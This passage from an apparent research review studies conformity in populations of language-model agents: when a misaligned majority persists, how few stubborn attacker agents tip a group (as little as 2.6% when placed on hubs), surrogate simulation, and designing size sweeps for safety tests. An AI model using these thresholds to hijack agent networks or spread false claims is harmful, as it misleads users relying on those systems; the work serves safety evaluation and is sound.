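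With h = 0.1, the three steady states are at m = 0.97, −0.20 and −0.93. The unstable state at −0.20 corresponds to 60% support for B. If more than 60% of a large group starts with B, support for B grows to about 97%. If fewer do, the group moves to A. A test that always starts from an even split would never show the group moving to B.

The boundary rises with the majority force, from 0 at β = 1 to 0.14 at β = 1.5 and 0.54 at β = 4. Models that follow majorities more closely therefore need a stronger bias to be safe from this kind of trap. De Marzo and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller model in each of three families. For most opinion pairs the larger model had the higher β, though the difference was pronounced only in the Qwen2.5 family.

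By this criterion, a misaligned majority can persist for more than 60% of opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. These shares are predictions from the fitted values of β and h. To check the boundary, De Marzo and colleagues selected 20 opinion pairs for each of the nine models and ran each pair ten times with 95% of the agents starting on the disfavoured side. The boundary separated the pairs that stayed misaligned from those that recovered. Changing the wording of the prompt preserved the shape of P(m) but shifted β and h somewhat, so a pair could be inside the boundary with one prompt and outside it with another.

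### Tipping points

An attacker can create the bad starting majority. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents, which always supported "biological sex classification", to 50 Gemma agents that had settled on the other opinion. The 50 regular agents switched and did not switch back after the stubborn agents left. In the corresponding test with renewable energy, 225 stubborn agents moved the group, but it returned to its original opinion once they were gone.

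The model also predicts how many stubborn agents it takes. Let z be the number of stubborn agents divided by the number of regular ones, and let s be 1 if they support A and −1 if they support B. Regular agents respond to the average opinion of everyone they see, M, which satisfies

M = tanh(β(M + h)) + z(s − M)

As z rises, the group's current majority and the unstable state again move together and merge. This happens at

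z_c = β·sech²[β(M_c + h)] − 1

where M_c is the value of M at the merging point. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, z_c is about 0.28 for stubborn agents that push the group from A to B. That is 15 attackers for 50 regular agents and 171 for 600, or about 22% of all agents in both cases. Just below this point, 80% of the regular agents still support A, so someone monitoring the group would see a comfortable majority shortly before it collapsed. Pushing the group back from B to A takes only 11 stubborn agents per 100 regular ones, because the agents' own bias helps.

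The tipping points measured by De Marzo and colleagues were generally close to these predictions. In some cases, stubborn agents making up less than 10% of the group were enough to tip it. However, the researchers' procedure may have affected the measurements. They changed the number of stubborn agents step by step and measured the group after 50 updates at each level, an average of one per regular agent. A group that was still changing when they measured it would appear to tip later than it would with more time.

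In this model, the tipping point is the same share of the group at every size. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds in *Indirect tipping*, using the naming game with some agents that always used the same word. As the population grew, the share needed to overturn an established word could rise or fall, depending on the model and the words, before settling at a constant value. A tipping point measured in a small group can therefore make a large group look more or less secure than it is.

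### Why a large group stays in a bad state

The steady-state equation describes a very large group. In a finite group, even a stable majority can break up if enough agents happen to leave it at about the same time. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, a group that has settled on B must drift from 97% support for B to below 60% before its average tendency carries it the rest of the way to A. That requires three agents to switch in a group of six, but more than 200 in a group of 600, while the others keep pulling them back toward B.

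The same formula for P(m) describes a simple magnet whose atoms tend to align with the average direction of all the others, so physicists have already studied how long this takes. Ma, Sudakow and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of feedback Ising model*, give the time to switch between two stable states as growing like e^(CN). The constant C approaches zero as β falls to 1. den Hollander and Jovanovski (2019), in *Glauber dynamics on the Erdős-Rényi random graph*, state the exponent when there is also a bias:

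escape time ≈ K·exp(Nβ[F(m_u) − F(m_b)])

F(m) = −m²/2 − hm + (1/β)[((1 + m)/2)·ln((1 + m)/2) + ((1 − m)/2)·ln((1 − m)/2)]

Here m_b is the bad steady state, m_u is the unstable one, and K approaches a constant as the group grows. The difference between the two values of F acts like the height of a hill the group has to climb. For β = 2 and h = 0.1, the exponent is 0.158N, so adding 15 agents multiplies the escape time by about ten.

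The table shows the average number of rounds until most agents support A under De Marzo and colleagues' update rule. A round is one update per agent. Each group starts with all its agents supporting B, although they lean towards A. β is 2 in all three columns, so the boundary is at h = 0.27.

| Agents | Rounds, h = 0.1 | Rounds, h = 0.2 | Rounds, h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 43 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 | 400 | 42 | about 10 |
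| 50 | 46,000 | 140 | about 11 |
| 100 | 120 million | 950 | about 11 |
| 600 | about 10⁴² | about 300 billion | about 11 |

Suppose a researcher tests the agents with h = 0.1 for 100 rounds. About nine in ten groups of six would recover, and the researcher might conclude that these agents correct a bad majority by themselves. With 50 agents, about one run in 500 would recover. With 600, the group would in practice never recover, although each agent responds to a given majority as it did in the small test. With h = 0.3, the conclusion from the small test would also hold for larger groups, because beyond the boundary recovery takes about the same time at every size.

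Recovery in a small group is therefore weak evidence unless the researcher also knows how recovery time changes with size. In this example, even comparing groups of six and 20 agents would help. Between those sizes, the average time rises ninefold with h = 0.1, doubles with h = 0.2 and hardly changes with h = 0.3. Whether misalignment counts as "persistent" can also depend on the length of the test. With h = 0.2, groups of 50 agents take an average of 140 rounds to escape, so most would still be misaligned after 50 rounds, but few would be after 500.

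These figures assume that β and h stay the same as the group grows. De Marzo and colleagues found that β stayed stable or rose slightly, and the bias weakened, as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents. According to *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), consensus breaks down above some finite group size only if the measured β falls below 1 as N grows.

A group can also become trapped in one state as it grows. *Growth-induced breaking and unbreaking of ergodicity in fully-connected spin systems* (2014) analyses the same kind of magnet as it gains members. Each new member makes the group less likely to switch states, and eventually it stays in one for good. An agent network that settles on a bad convention while small may therefore have only a limited time to recover by chance.

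### When agents meet only their neighbours

In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, every agent sees the whole group, and in the original naming game any two agents can meet. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) changes the naming game so that agents can meet only their neighbours. It uses the same stored responses in simulated networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents.

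In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word won most runs on every topology and at every size. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When any two agents could meet, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in all runs with larger populations. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. Larger populations made the outcome more certain on both topologies, but a different word won on each.

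Fixed neighbours also restored agreement in one of the cases where large Llama populations had remained mixed. With four neighbours each, agents choosing between "old" and "young" always reached agreement at every population size, whereas they never did when any two agents could meet. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links before every meeting but kept each agent's number of links the same, agreement disappeared again. The agents apparently needed to meet the same partners repeatedly. Agents choosing between "less" and "more" still almost never reached agreement, whatever the topology.

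They also measured the tipping point with 10,000 agents. The tipping point is the share of committed agents at which half of the runs switched to the other word. The table gives the median over all models, word pairs and directions.

| Position of the committed agents | Network with large hubs | Network with more equal numbers of links |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the most links | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
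| Agents with the fewest links | 34.9% | 15.4% |

An attacker who can take over the hubs needs about a sixth as many agents as one who places them at random. The effect of topology depended on the model. Displacing the favoured word among Phi-4 agents took a median of 28.8% committed agents when every agent could meet every other, and 12.8% when each had four fixed neighbours. Among Llama agents, the same change in topology raised the median from 23.7% to 30.7%. A tipping point measured in a fully connected group can therefore overstate or understate the security of a sparse network, although Passaro and colleagues found that it more often overstated it.

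*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reaches a different conclusion using another task. Its simulations include up to 10,000 agents, which revise their confidence in a claim according to measured rules. Algebraic connectivity, a standard measure of how well connected a network is, did not explain the population's final confidence. Populations based on four of the eight models confidently adopted false claims. The two results conflict less than the title suggests, because topology also rarely changed the winning word in Passaro and colleagues' simulations. It had larger effects there on how quickly agents agreed and how many attackers were needed.

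Topology could also change the escape times. Den Hollander and Jovanovski proved that they still grow exponentially on dense random networks, where each agent is linked to a fixed fraction of the others. On a grid, by contrast, a small patch of neighbouring agents might recover first and then convert the agents around it. A larger grid would have more places where this could begin, so recovery might become easier as the network grows. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) presents a method for separating conformity from bias among identical agents on a square grid, which could help test this.

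### Agents with only two options and no task

Both sets of experiments give agents two options, and every agent in a group runs on the same model. A third option could give a group another outcome to settle on, and a mixture of models could include some that resist the majority. The agents also have no work to do and no tools. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, the prompt tells each agent only what the others support, which probably makes it more likely to follow them than if it could look up the answer. If evidence from a tool lowers β or strengthens the bias towards the right answer, it could move a group out of the region where bad majorities persist. The naming game rewards agreement directly, so its agents have no reason to prefer an accurate word to a popular one.

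Some measurements hardly change with group size. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80% of the agents privately oppose a policy but have instructions to fit in with a group that they believe supports it. The conformity rate was 64.7% with ten agents, 60.0% with 20, 55.3% with 30 and 61.2% with 40, with no significant trend. Much of the pressure to conform comes from the instructions, and that pressure is the same in a group of ten as in a group of 40. The range of group sizes is also narrow. In the naming game, some outcomes were certain with two agents and others were still uncertain with thousands, so a flat result between ten and 40 can't rule out a change at 600.

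## Simulating a large network from the measured responses of single agents

The simulated agents in the largest naming games were surrogate agents, simple statistical rules that reproduce the measured choices of a single live agent. Adding surrogates to a simulation takes almost no compute, so a researcher can study networks far too large to run live. But the results are useful only if live agents in a large network would respond as the single agent did when measured.

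### From one agent's answers to a simulated network

To build a surrogate, a researcher puts a single agent in many situations it could meet in the network and records its choices. In a study of false claims, each situation might be a set of messages in which a certain share support the claim. The researcher then fits a curve that gives the probability of each choice and runs one copy of it for each agent in the large network. To check the simulation, the researcher compares small simulated networks with live ones of the same size.

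The formula that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to agents' conformity can serve as such a curve. Another way to write it is

P(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2β(m + h)))

This is an ordinary logistic regression with slope 2β and intercept 2βh. Suppose the true values are β = 2 and h = 0.1, and the researcher collects 250 answers, half with 75% of peers supporting A and half with 75% supporting B. The standard error of β is then about 0.2. An estimate this precise is enough to show that a large group can get trapped with the wrong majority, but not to predict how long it would stay there. For a group of 50, the predicted escape time is roughly 850 times longer with β = 2.2 than with β = 1.8. For 600 agents, the factor is about 10³⁵, although in practice the group would never escape with either value.

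*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, by Igor Itkin, sets out the method as a step-by-step procedure and applies it to eight published simulations, including a model economy, a social network and an epidemic, but no safety tests. Collecting 6,000 decisions from DeepSeek for the economy simulation cost $0.67.

Before fitting anything, Itkin checks whether the outcome depends on the agents' behaviour at all. In the model economy, EconAgent, each household is a language model that decides every month whether to work and how much to spend. The EconAgent paper reports a correlation of −0.918 between unemployment and economic output, in line with real economies. But when households decide whether to work by tossing a coin, the correlation is −0.998, so matching this outcome is no evidence that a surrogate captures the agents' behaviour. The same check is useful in safety tests. If 500 agents fail independently,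 at least one failure is almost certain whether each fails 1% or 5% of the time, so reproducing that outcome is little evidence that a surrogate is accurate.

The single agent also has to answer under the same conditions as the agents in the network. When Itkin asked DeepSeek to reason before each decision, the simulated correlation between unemployment and inflation changed from −0.43 to −0.73. A surrogate fitted to quick answers may therefore be wrong for agents that reason first.

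Finally, surrogates should draw their choices at random from the fitted probabilities instead of always making the most likely choice. Suppose agents change their minds in 10% of conversations. A rule that always predicts "no change" is right 90% of the time, but in a population of surrogates that follow it, no agent ever changes its mind. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports a milder version of this problem. Its surrogates matched the language model's overall rate of opinion change more closely at a point in training when they predicted single decisions slightly less accurately.

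### When an average can replace the population

The simplest surrogate simulation tracks only the population's average. Itkin's theory predicts the size of the resulting error, which depends mainly on what each agent sees.

Suppose every agent sees the same signal g, such as the current average opinion on a shared board. If xᵢ is the opinion of agent i, a simple rule for updating it is

xᵢ(t + 1) = a·xᵢ(t) + f(g(t)) + noiseᵢ(t)

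Here a is the weight of the agent's previous opinion and f is its response to the signal. Averaging over all N agents gives

g(t + 1) = a·g(t) + f(g(t)) + average noise

If each agent's noise is independent and has standard deviation σ, the average noise across N agents has standard deviation σ/√N. The error from tracking only the average is therefore ten times smaller with 600 agents than with six. This holds for any response f, because every agent responds to the same g.

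If the agents belong to B communities, each with its own slightly different signal, adding agents to the existing communities doesn't average out the differences between communities, so the error levels off at a floor. This floor falls in proportion to 1/√B as the number of communities grows. If agents see only their neighbours, the error depends on how they are linked.

| What each agent sees | Error from tracking one average | What to track instead |
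|---|---|---|
| One signal for the whole network | Falls as 1/√N | Nothing more is needed |
| A signal shared within its community | Levels off at a floor | One average per community |
| Its neighbours' messages | Depends on the links | Pairs of linked agents, or every agent |

A platform's design can change which row it belongs in. In Itkin's simulation of the social network OASIS, the error nearly vanished when all agents saw a single ranking of popular posts, but it levelled off when each community of interest had its own feed.

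A reconstruction of Smallville, a simulated town of 25 language-model agents, shows how much the links between agents can matter. In the original simulation, news of a party spread by word of mouth to 13 agents. Itkin measured how readily DeepSeek passes on an invitation and simulated the spread, but did not have the town's actual network of acquaintances. The news reached about seven agents when each had about four acquaintances, 11.4 on average with six, and about 19 with ten. When every informed agent could talk to everyone, it reached all 25. A forecast of how far a false claim spreads would have the same weakness if the researcher knew the agents' responses but had to guess their links.

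These laws cover only the error from averaging and assume that the fitted response is correct. If the fitted curve is off by five percentage points, it may stay off by about that much no matter how many agents the simulation contains.

### Two failed predictions and response curvature

Itkin tested the theory with predictions registered in advance. Three held on networks not used to develop the method: the error fell with N for a common signal, levelled off for communities and followed the link structure for neighbours.

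A second set of tests used responses fitted to DeepSeek's decisions in the model economy. The simulated population received a common signal, a separate random distortion of it for each agent, or a distortion shared within each community. There were five predictions:

- With a common signal, the error falls as 1/√N.
- With separate distortions, it also falls as 1/√N.
- With shared distortions, it levels off as N grows.
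- That floor falls as 1/√B.
- Tracking one average per community removes the floor.

All five held for decisions about spending, but the second and fourth failed for decisions about whether to work. With separate distortions, the error stayed at 0.018 from 100 agents to 3,200. The community floor should have fallen to a quarter of its initial value as the number of communities rose from five to 80, but it only about halved.

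Itkin traced both failures to the shape of the response. The spending response was close to a straight line, but the work response curved strongly as it levelled off. With such a curve, averaging what agents see gives the wrong result even when the distortions cancel out. For example, agents might repeat a claim 60% of the time if 40% of their messages support it, 90% of the time if 60% do, and 96% of the time if 80% do. If half the agents see 40% support and half see 80%, average support is 60%, which suggests a repeat rate of 90%. The actual rate is the average of 60% and 96%, or 78%, and adding agents doesn't close the gap.

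If b is this gap and v is the variance of a single agent's deviation, the error stops falling at around

N* = v/b²

For the work response, the fitted curve gives a gap of 0.018, exactly the observed error. It also predicts that the community floor should fall by a factor of about 2.0, and the measured factor was 1.93. Itkin found the explanation only after the predictions had failed, but one calculated number explains both failures. The value of N* is less certain. For the work response, the formula gives 29 agents, while the simulations show about 140. For the spending response, the formula gives about 25,000.

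The check on other models used 13 sets of responses from models by DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Twelve matched all three central predictions: a common signal averages out, a community signal leaves a floor, and tracking each community repairs it. GPT-4o-mini was the exception because its repair was weaker than the required factor of two. Whether separate distortions averaged out depended on how curved each model's response was.

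The evidence has two weaknesses. Itkin stored the predictions in the project's own repository together with the results, so no one can prove from the record which came first. More importantly, the populations in these tests were made of fitted responses, so the tests show when an average can replace many surrogates, but not whether the surrogates behave like live agents.

### Surrogates against live agents

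The follow-up study, *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026), addresses that second question. It compared surrogates with 9,455 recorded runs of 32 live agents that revised yes-or-no opinions over eight rounds. Every surrogate simulated each agent separately, but the surrogates differed in the information they used. Those that used the neighbours' opinions better predicted an agent's next opinion in all 16 combinations of model, task and test. On new questions, they also forecast the group's average opinion more accurately, by about 1.6 percentage points of support. When the network was also new, the gain was too uncertain to confirm.

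One kind of accuracy can improve while the other gets worse. Itkin chose the case in the table because it showed this so clearly. It uses Llama 3.1 8B, new subjective questions and new networks. Log loss measures errors in predicting single decisions, and lower is better. The last column is the average error in the share of agents that hold an opinion.

| Information the surrogate uses, besides the agent's own opinions and the round | Log loss | Group error |
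|---|---|---|
| None | 0.224 | 9 points |
| Population average | 0.183 | 21 points |
| Population average and neighbours' opinions | 0.145 | 27 points |

The surrogate that predicted single decisions best produced the worst group forecast. In the log-loss test, each prediction starts from the true state of the live group, but in a simulation, surrogates respond to one another, so a small error in one round changes what all of them see in the next. A surrogate that ignores its peers can't pass on errors this way.

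Itkin also fitted surrogates to live groups of 16 and tested them on groups of 16 to 128 over three rounds. The error did not consistently fall as the groups grew. This doesn't contradict the 1/√N law, since these surrogates were not averages and had fitting errors of their own, but it does mean that the law doesn't guarantee that an untested surrogate will be accurate at 600 agents. Fitting also needs situations in which agents disagree. In nine of 23 combinations of model and question, all the agents gave the same answer throughout the fitting run, so the run provided no information about how they influence each other.

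It also helps to measure agents' responses to the specific content being simulated. In tests on 20 new statements, a surrogate fitted to Gemma's answers on older questions mispredicted the group's response by 27 percentage points on average. Fitting it to Gemma's answers on each new statement reduced the average error to 11 points, though the new fitting runs were also longer.

Much larger comparisons exist outside safety research. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *APS*, simulated public reactions to a fictional chemical attack. Up to 10 million live agents chose among five options over eight rounds. The study measured the distance between the live agents' final distribution of choices and the one a learned surrogate produced, with 0 meaning identical. The distance was 0.166 for 10,000 agents, 0.179 for 100,000, 0.223 for a million and 0.264 for 10 million. The error grew with the population,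 but the two largest runs also used a different language model, so size may not be the cause.

Their own method keeps some live agents in the simulation. In each round, it queries a selection of agents and copies their answers to similar agents. It then queries a random sample of the remaining agents and uses the differences between their real and copied answers to correct the totals. With 10,000 agents and the same number of model calls, this correction reduced the distance from 0.075 to 0.019. A safety researcher could check surrogates similarly, by presenting a live agent with situations that arise in a simulated network of 600. This would also show whether the large network creates situations that the original measurements never covered.

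### Critical group sizes

A surrogate fitted in a small group is valid in a larger one only if agents respond to a 60% majority of 600 peers as they do to a 60% majority of ten. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, found that most of the models they tested respond differently as group size changes. Each agent saw a list of the others' choices between two meaningless letters, then chose one itself. The majority force β generally fell as the group grew. According to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, the version published in *Science Advances* in 2026 reports the same decline.

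From this decline, the researchers calculated a critical group size for each model, beyond which the group is unlikely to reach full agreement in any reasonable time. In a group that has almost agreed, each agent still picks the minority option with a probability of about e^(−2β). The average number of dissenters is therefore about N·e^(−2β), which equals one when

β = ½ ln N

The group often has no dissenters when β is higher, but nearly always has some when β is lower. The table gives the sizes that ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* reports for the published version, and the β that the formula implies at each size.

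| Model | Critical group size | β at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000, possibly more | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 | above 3.5 |

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* gives other figures, quoting about 50 for Llama 3 70B and making its own estimate of about 900 for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o estimate uses a different definition, the size at which β falls to 1 and no lasting majority can form.

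The difference between the definitions matters for safety because a group can be far above its critical size by the first definition and still be trapped with a harmful majority. Since ½ ln N rises with group size, a model whose β stays at 2 has a critical size of about 55 by that definition. Yet 600 such agents would still hold a majority of about 98%, with around 13 dissenters at any time. Only a much larger fall in β would free the group, to below about 1.37 for agents with a bias of h = 0.1 towards the better option.

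The experiment may also understate how easily real groups agree. In an interview for *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo described the set-up as "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". He expects goals or rewards to make coordination easier.

In the later study by De Marzo and colleagues, on misaligned majorities, β held steady or rose slightly as groups grew to 500 agents. That test used Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, none of which was in the earlier study. It also used meaningful opinions instead of letters, and the prompt described the peers as AI agents instead of friends. Any of these changes could explain the different result. It would be unsafe to assume that a bad majority won't last in large groups of newer models.

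### Reading a long list

Itkin proposes that β falls because models have trouble reading long lists. An agent shown 1,000 names and letters may not notice that 52% support one option, even if it would follow that majority once it knew. To test this, Itkin repeated the original experiment with six models. β fell as the group grew for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B. It stayed at about 1.9 for DeepSeek, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even slim majorities at every group size.

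Itkin then added a tally to the prompt, stating how many agents supported each option. GPT-4o's β no longer fell as the group grew, and DeepSeek's β, which had not been falling, stayed the same. This is good evidence that group size alone doesn't make GPT-4o less likely to follow the majority. However, the tally also made the prompt one sentence longer and drew attention to the majority, and either could have affected the answers.

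Other evidence suggests that GPT-4o can read the list. As a control, Itkin asked it which opinion was more common, and its performance did not decline as the list grew. A model that can identify the majority in a long list doesn't have the kind of reading problem proposed. Itkin nevertheless counts the result in favour of the reading explanation, because it shows that a longer prompt alone doesn't cause the decline.

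The earlier study by De Marzo and colleagues ran a similar test and reached the opposite conclusion from Itkin's. They asked models for the more frequent letter in sequences where each letter made up 40% to 60% of the total. GPT-4o was right 82.5% of the time with 51 letters and 76% with 501. If its mistakes followed the conformity curve, 76% would correspond to a β of about 6.5, three times the 2.2 implied by its critical group size of 80. De Marzo and colleagues attribute the decline in β to the social nature of the question. But their sequences contained only letters, which may be easier to read than a list with a name beside each one.

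A third explanation fits the results for GPT-4o better than either of these. The model may be able to count the opinions but not do so unless something prompts it to. A question about the majority would make it count, and a tally would make counting unnecessary. An experiment that asks agents to name the more common opinion before they choose their own, without giving them a tally, could separate the explanations.

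| Why β falls | With a tally | When agents first name the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can't read long lists | β stops falling | β still falls |
| Agents can count but don't do so unprompted | β stops falling | β stops falling |
| Agents follow large groups less | β still falls | β still falls |

Itkin has run the first test, and the result is evidence against the third row for GPT-4o. The second test should use the original list of names and letters and compare group sizes at the same majority share. Replacing the list with just a tally, ranging from 6 of 10 to 600 of 1,000, would also show whether prompt length matters. Explaining the conflict between the two studies by De Marzo and colleagues would require running each study's models with the other's prompts and opinions.

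The shape of the curve also needs checking. According to Itkin, a 75% majority persuaded agents every time at every group size, and only their response to slim majorities weakened as groups grew. The conformity formula can't describe both facts. At β = 1, it gives agents a 73% chance of following a 75% majority, which is too low to sustain that majority. If agents always follow it instead, the majority would last indefinitely, and a falling β would stop large undecided groups from agreeing but would not help a group recover from a bad majority.

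A researcher can make a forecast without settling the explanation, because one agent is enough to measure the response at full size. The researcher shows the agent a made-up list of 599 opinions and varies the majority. At about five tokens per line, 250 such queries take roughly 750,000 tokens, while a live run in which each of 600 agents updates ten times takes about 18 million. The opinions should be presented as they will be in the deployed system. If the platform will show agents a vote count, a β measured with a long list could be far too low, and the forecast would understate how firmly the group holds on to a bad majority.

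## Running live agents at several network sizes

Showing one agent a made-up list of 599 opinions measures how it responds to a large group, but learning which situations 600 agents would create for one another requires running them live. In a size sweep, a researcher runs the same test with several different numbers of agents and changes everything else only according to a stated rule.

### Choosing the sizes and the rules

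Network sizes spaced by a roughly constant factor, such as 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500, are more informative than equally spaced ones. Most of the quantities change with the logarithm, a power or an exponential of the number of agents, N, and these three patterns are hard to distinguish over a narrow range of sizes. For example, an error that shrinks as 1/√N falls by 55% between 5 and 25 agents but by 90% between 5 and 500.

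As the network grows, an experiment can hold constant either the attackers' share or their number. The five networks have 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 attackers if the share is fixed at 20%, or one attacker each if the number is fixed. The five-agent runs are the same in both versions, so they only need to be done once. A smaller share needs a larger starting network; at 5%, the smallest network must have 20 agents to include one attacker.

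A sweep that keeps four links per agent and a sweep of complete graphs can also start from the same five-agent runs, because five agents with four links each already form a complete graph.

Larger networks usually need more rounds. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of coordination problems, used 2D + 1 rounds for tasks that involve the whole network, where D is the network's diameter. This gives a message time to cross the network and a reply time to come back. In a network of 500 agents with four random links each, D is about seven, which gives 15 rounds. The simplest solution is to run every size for 15 rounds and save the answers after each round. The researcher can then compare networks after the same number of rounds or after 2D + 1 rounds, using each network's own D.

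No set of rules keeps everything constant as the network grows. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) points out that two agents in a large population may never meet again. If each agent gets one random partner per round, any two agents in a group of six meet three times in 15 rounds on average. In a group of 600, they meet about once in every 40 runs of that length. A defence that relies on agents remembering who lied to them could therefore fail in the larger group even if each agent's memory works equally well.

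Each size also needs two controls, one without attackers and one in which agents receive the same inputs but exchange no messages. Yang and colleagues' security survey calls a failure "inherited" if it remains largely unchanged without the interaction. Without the second control, if failures rise when the network grows from 5 agents to 500, the reason might only be that 100 times as many agents could fail.

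### Random graphs and repeated runs

Two random graphs with the same number of agents and links can give different results, so a sweep needs several graphs per size. Suppose failure rates vary between graphs with standard deviation σ_g, and between repeated runs on one graph with standard deviation σ_r. The average over G graphs with R runs each then has the variance

σ_g²/G + σ_r²/(GR)

If σ_g is 10 percentage points and σ_r is 20, ten runs on each of five graphs give a standard error of 5.3 points, while one run on each of 50 graphs gives 3.2. Two runs on each of 25 graphs give 3.5 and also show how much the graphs differ, which is probably worth the small loss of precision.

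If agents have different roles, the researcher should also vary which agent position each role occupies. Bajaj and colleagues argue that a sequential system's accuracy and fairness should each be described as a distribution over possible orderings, and that the width of this distribution is itself a safety property. Varying the positions could reveal that the worst arrangements get worse as the network grows, even if the average failure rate stays the same.

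### A message budget

The table gives the cost of one 15-round run at each size. In each round, every agent writes one 200-token message and sends it to all its neighbours. The figures leave out instructions and stored memories.

| Agents | Model calls | Tokens read, four links per agent | Tokens read, complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 15 | 225 | 180,000 | 630,000 |
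| 50 | 750 | 600,000 | 7.4 million |
| 150 | 2,250 | 1.8 million | 67 million |
| 500 | 7,500 | 6 million | 749 million |

Fifty runs at every size would take about 430 million tokens with four links per agent and 41 billion with complete graphs. Dropping the largest size would cut the complete-graph total by 91%, but only a formula could then cover the range between 150 and 500 agents.

Agents doing real work write messages of varying length, so a researcher should measure their token use in a pilot. In the application-building tasks of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose beyond that, so a budget extrapolated from eight agents would have been too low for larger teams.

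### Holding back the largest size

A curve that fits all five sizes may fit only because someone chose it after seeing the results. A stricter test is to fit the curve to the four smaller networks, write down a forecast for 500 agents, and only then run the 500-agent network.

Suppose attacks succeed in 10% of runs with 5 agents, 15% with 15, 22% with 50 and 33% with 150. A power of N, the number of agents, fits these figures closely and predicts 50% for 500 agents. A straight line in the logarithm of N misses the 50-agent figure by about four points, which could easily be chance, and predicts 41% for 500 agents. With 50 held-back runs at 500 agents, the standard error is about seven points, so those runs might not separate the two forecasts. About 200 runs would reduce it to 3.5 points. If that costs too much, the researcher can still reject formulas whose predictions are far off, such as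 one that predicts no change with size.

### Ordinary tasks

Several well-known sweeps with live agents measure task performance, not safety. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) introduced MacNet, in which agents improve a piece of work as they pass it along a network. In *OASIS*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the simulated social network that Itkin later used to test averages. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared ways of coordinating agents on tasks such as financial analysis and fixing software.

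| Study | Agents | Models in the sweep | Task | Result as N grew | Safety measure in the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* | 1 to 64, plus one critic per link | GPT-3.5 | Exam questions, code, writing | Quality rose, then levelled off | None |
| *OASIS* | 196; 10,196; 100,196 | Llama 3 8B | Advice on a personal dilemma | Advice became more varied and helpful | None |
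| Grötschla and colleagues | 4 to 16 | Ten models | Five coordination problems | Success generally fell | None |
| Grötschla and colleagues | 20 to 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | The same five problems | Success fell to near zero | None |
| Kim, Gu and colleagues | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work with tools | Performance rose, then levelled off or fell | None |

MacNet supports "over a thousand agents" only if you count critics as well as workers. The researchers repeatedly doubled the number of workers, from one to 64, and placed a separate agent on every link to criticise the work that passed through it. A network of 64 workers has 2,016 critics if every pair of workers is linked, but only 63 if the workers form a chain.

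Quality followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the number of workers, and the researchers consider about 16 workers a reasonable choice. For each topology, the curve has four parameters fitted to only seven sizes. A researcher who stopped before the curve began to flatten could not have estimated where it would level off.

MacNet's design also limits what it can show about safety. Work moves only forward through the network, so a false claim can't return to earlier agents. When a critic suggested a change, the worker made it 93% of the time. This compliance improved the work, but it might also make a malicious critic very effective, and the researchers did not test one.

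AgentsNet looks far more discouraging. Its agents can talk only to their neighbours and have to complete tasks such as electing a single leader, agreeing on a value, or pairing off without conflicts. The larger test used 81 networks. A run counts as solved only if the answers of the whole network are valid together, and this rule alone can make the success rate collapse as networks grow. If each agent does its part correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, four agents succeed in 81% of runs, 16 in 44% and 100 in 0.6%. Near-zero success with 100 agents is therefore possible even if each agent is as reliable as in a network of four. Grötschla and colleagues also calculated partial scores, which are a better basis for extrapolation.

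More importantly for safety, the transcripts show that agents generally accepted what their neighbours told them, including wrong assumptions about the shape of the network. All the agents were honest, so the study shows that mistakes can pass unchallenged but doesn't test how far a deliberate lie would spread.

The size at which coordination breaks down depends on the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 48% of the main benchmark and Gemini 2.5 Pro 80%, so the stronger model might have coordinated successfully in networks of more than 100 agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows that a new model generation can make a large difference. In one experiment, swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository. Larger swarms merged a smaller fraction of the code changes they proposed. The fraction fell steeply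 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which opened 876 and 980 changes with 80 agents but closed few of them.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most changes while also sharing files. A forecast based on its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, would have greatly underestimated how many changes it merged. Sharing files could make a network more or less safe, because agents that work on the same files can correct each other's mistakes but can also pass on a planted one.

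### Errors under different forms of coordination

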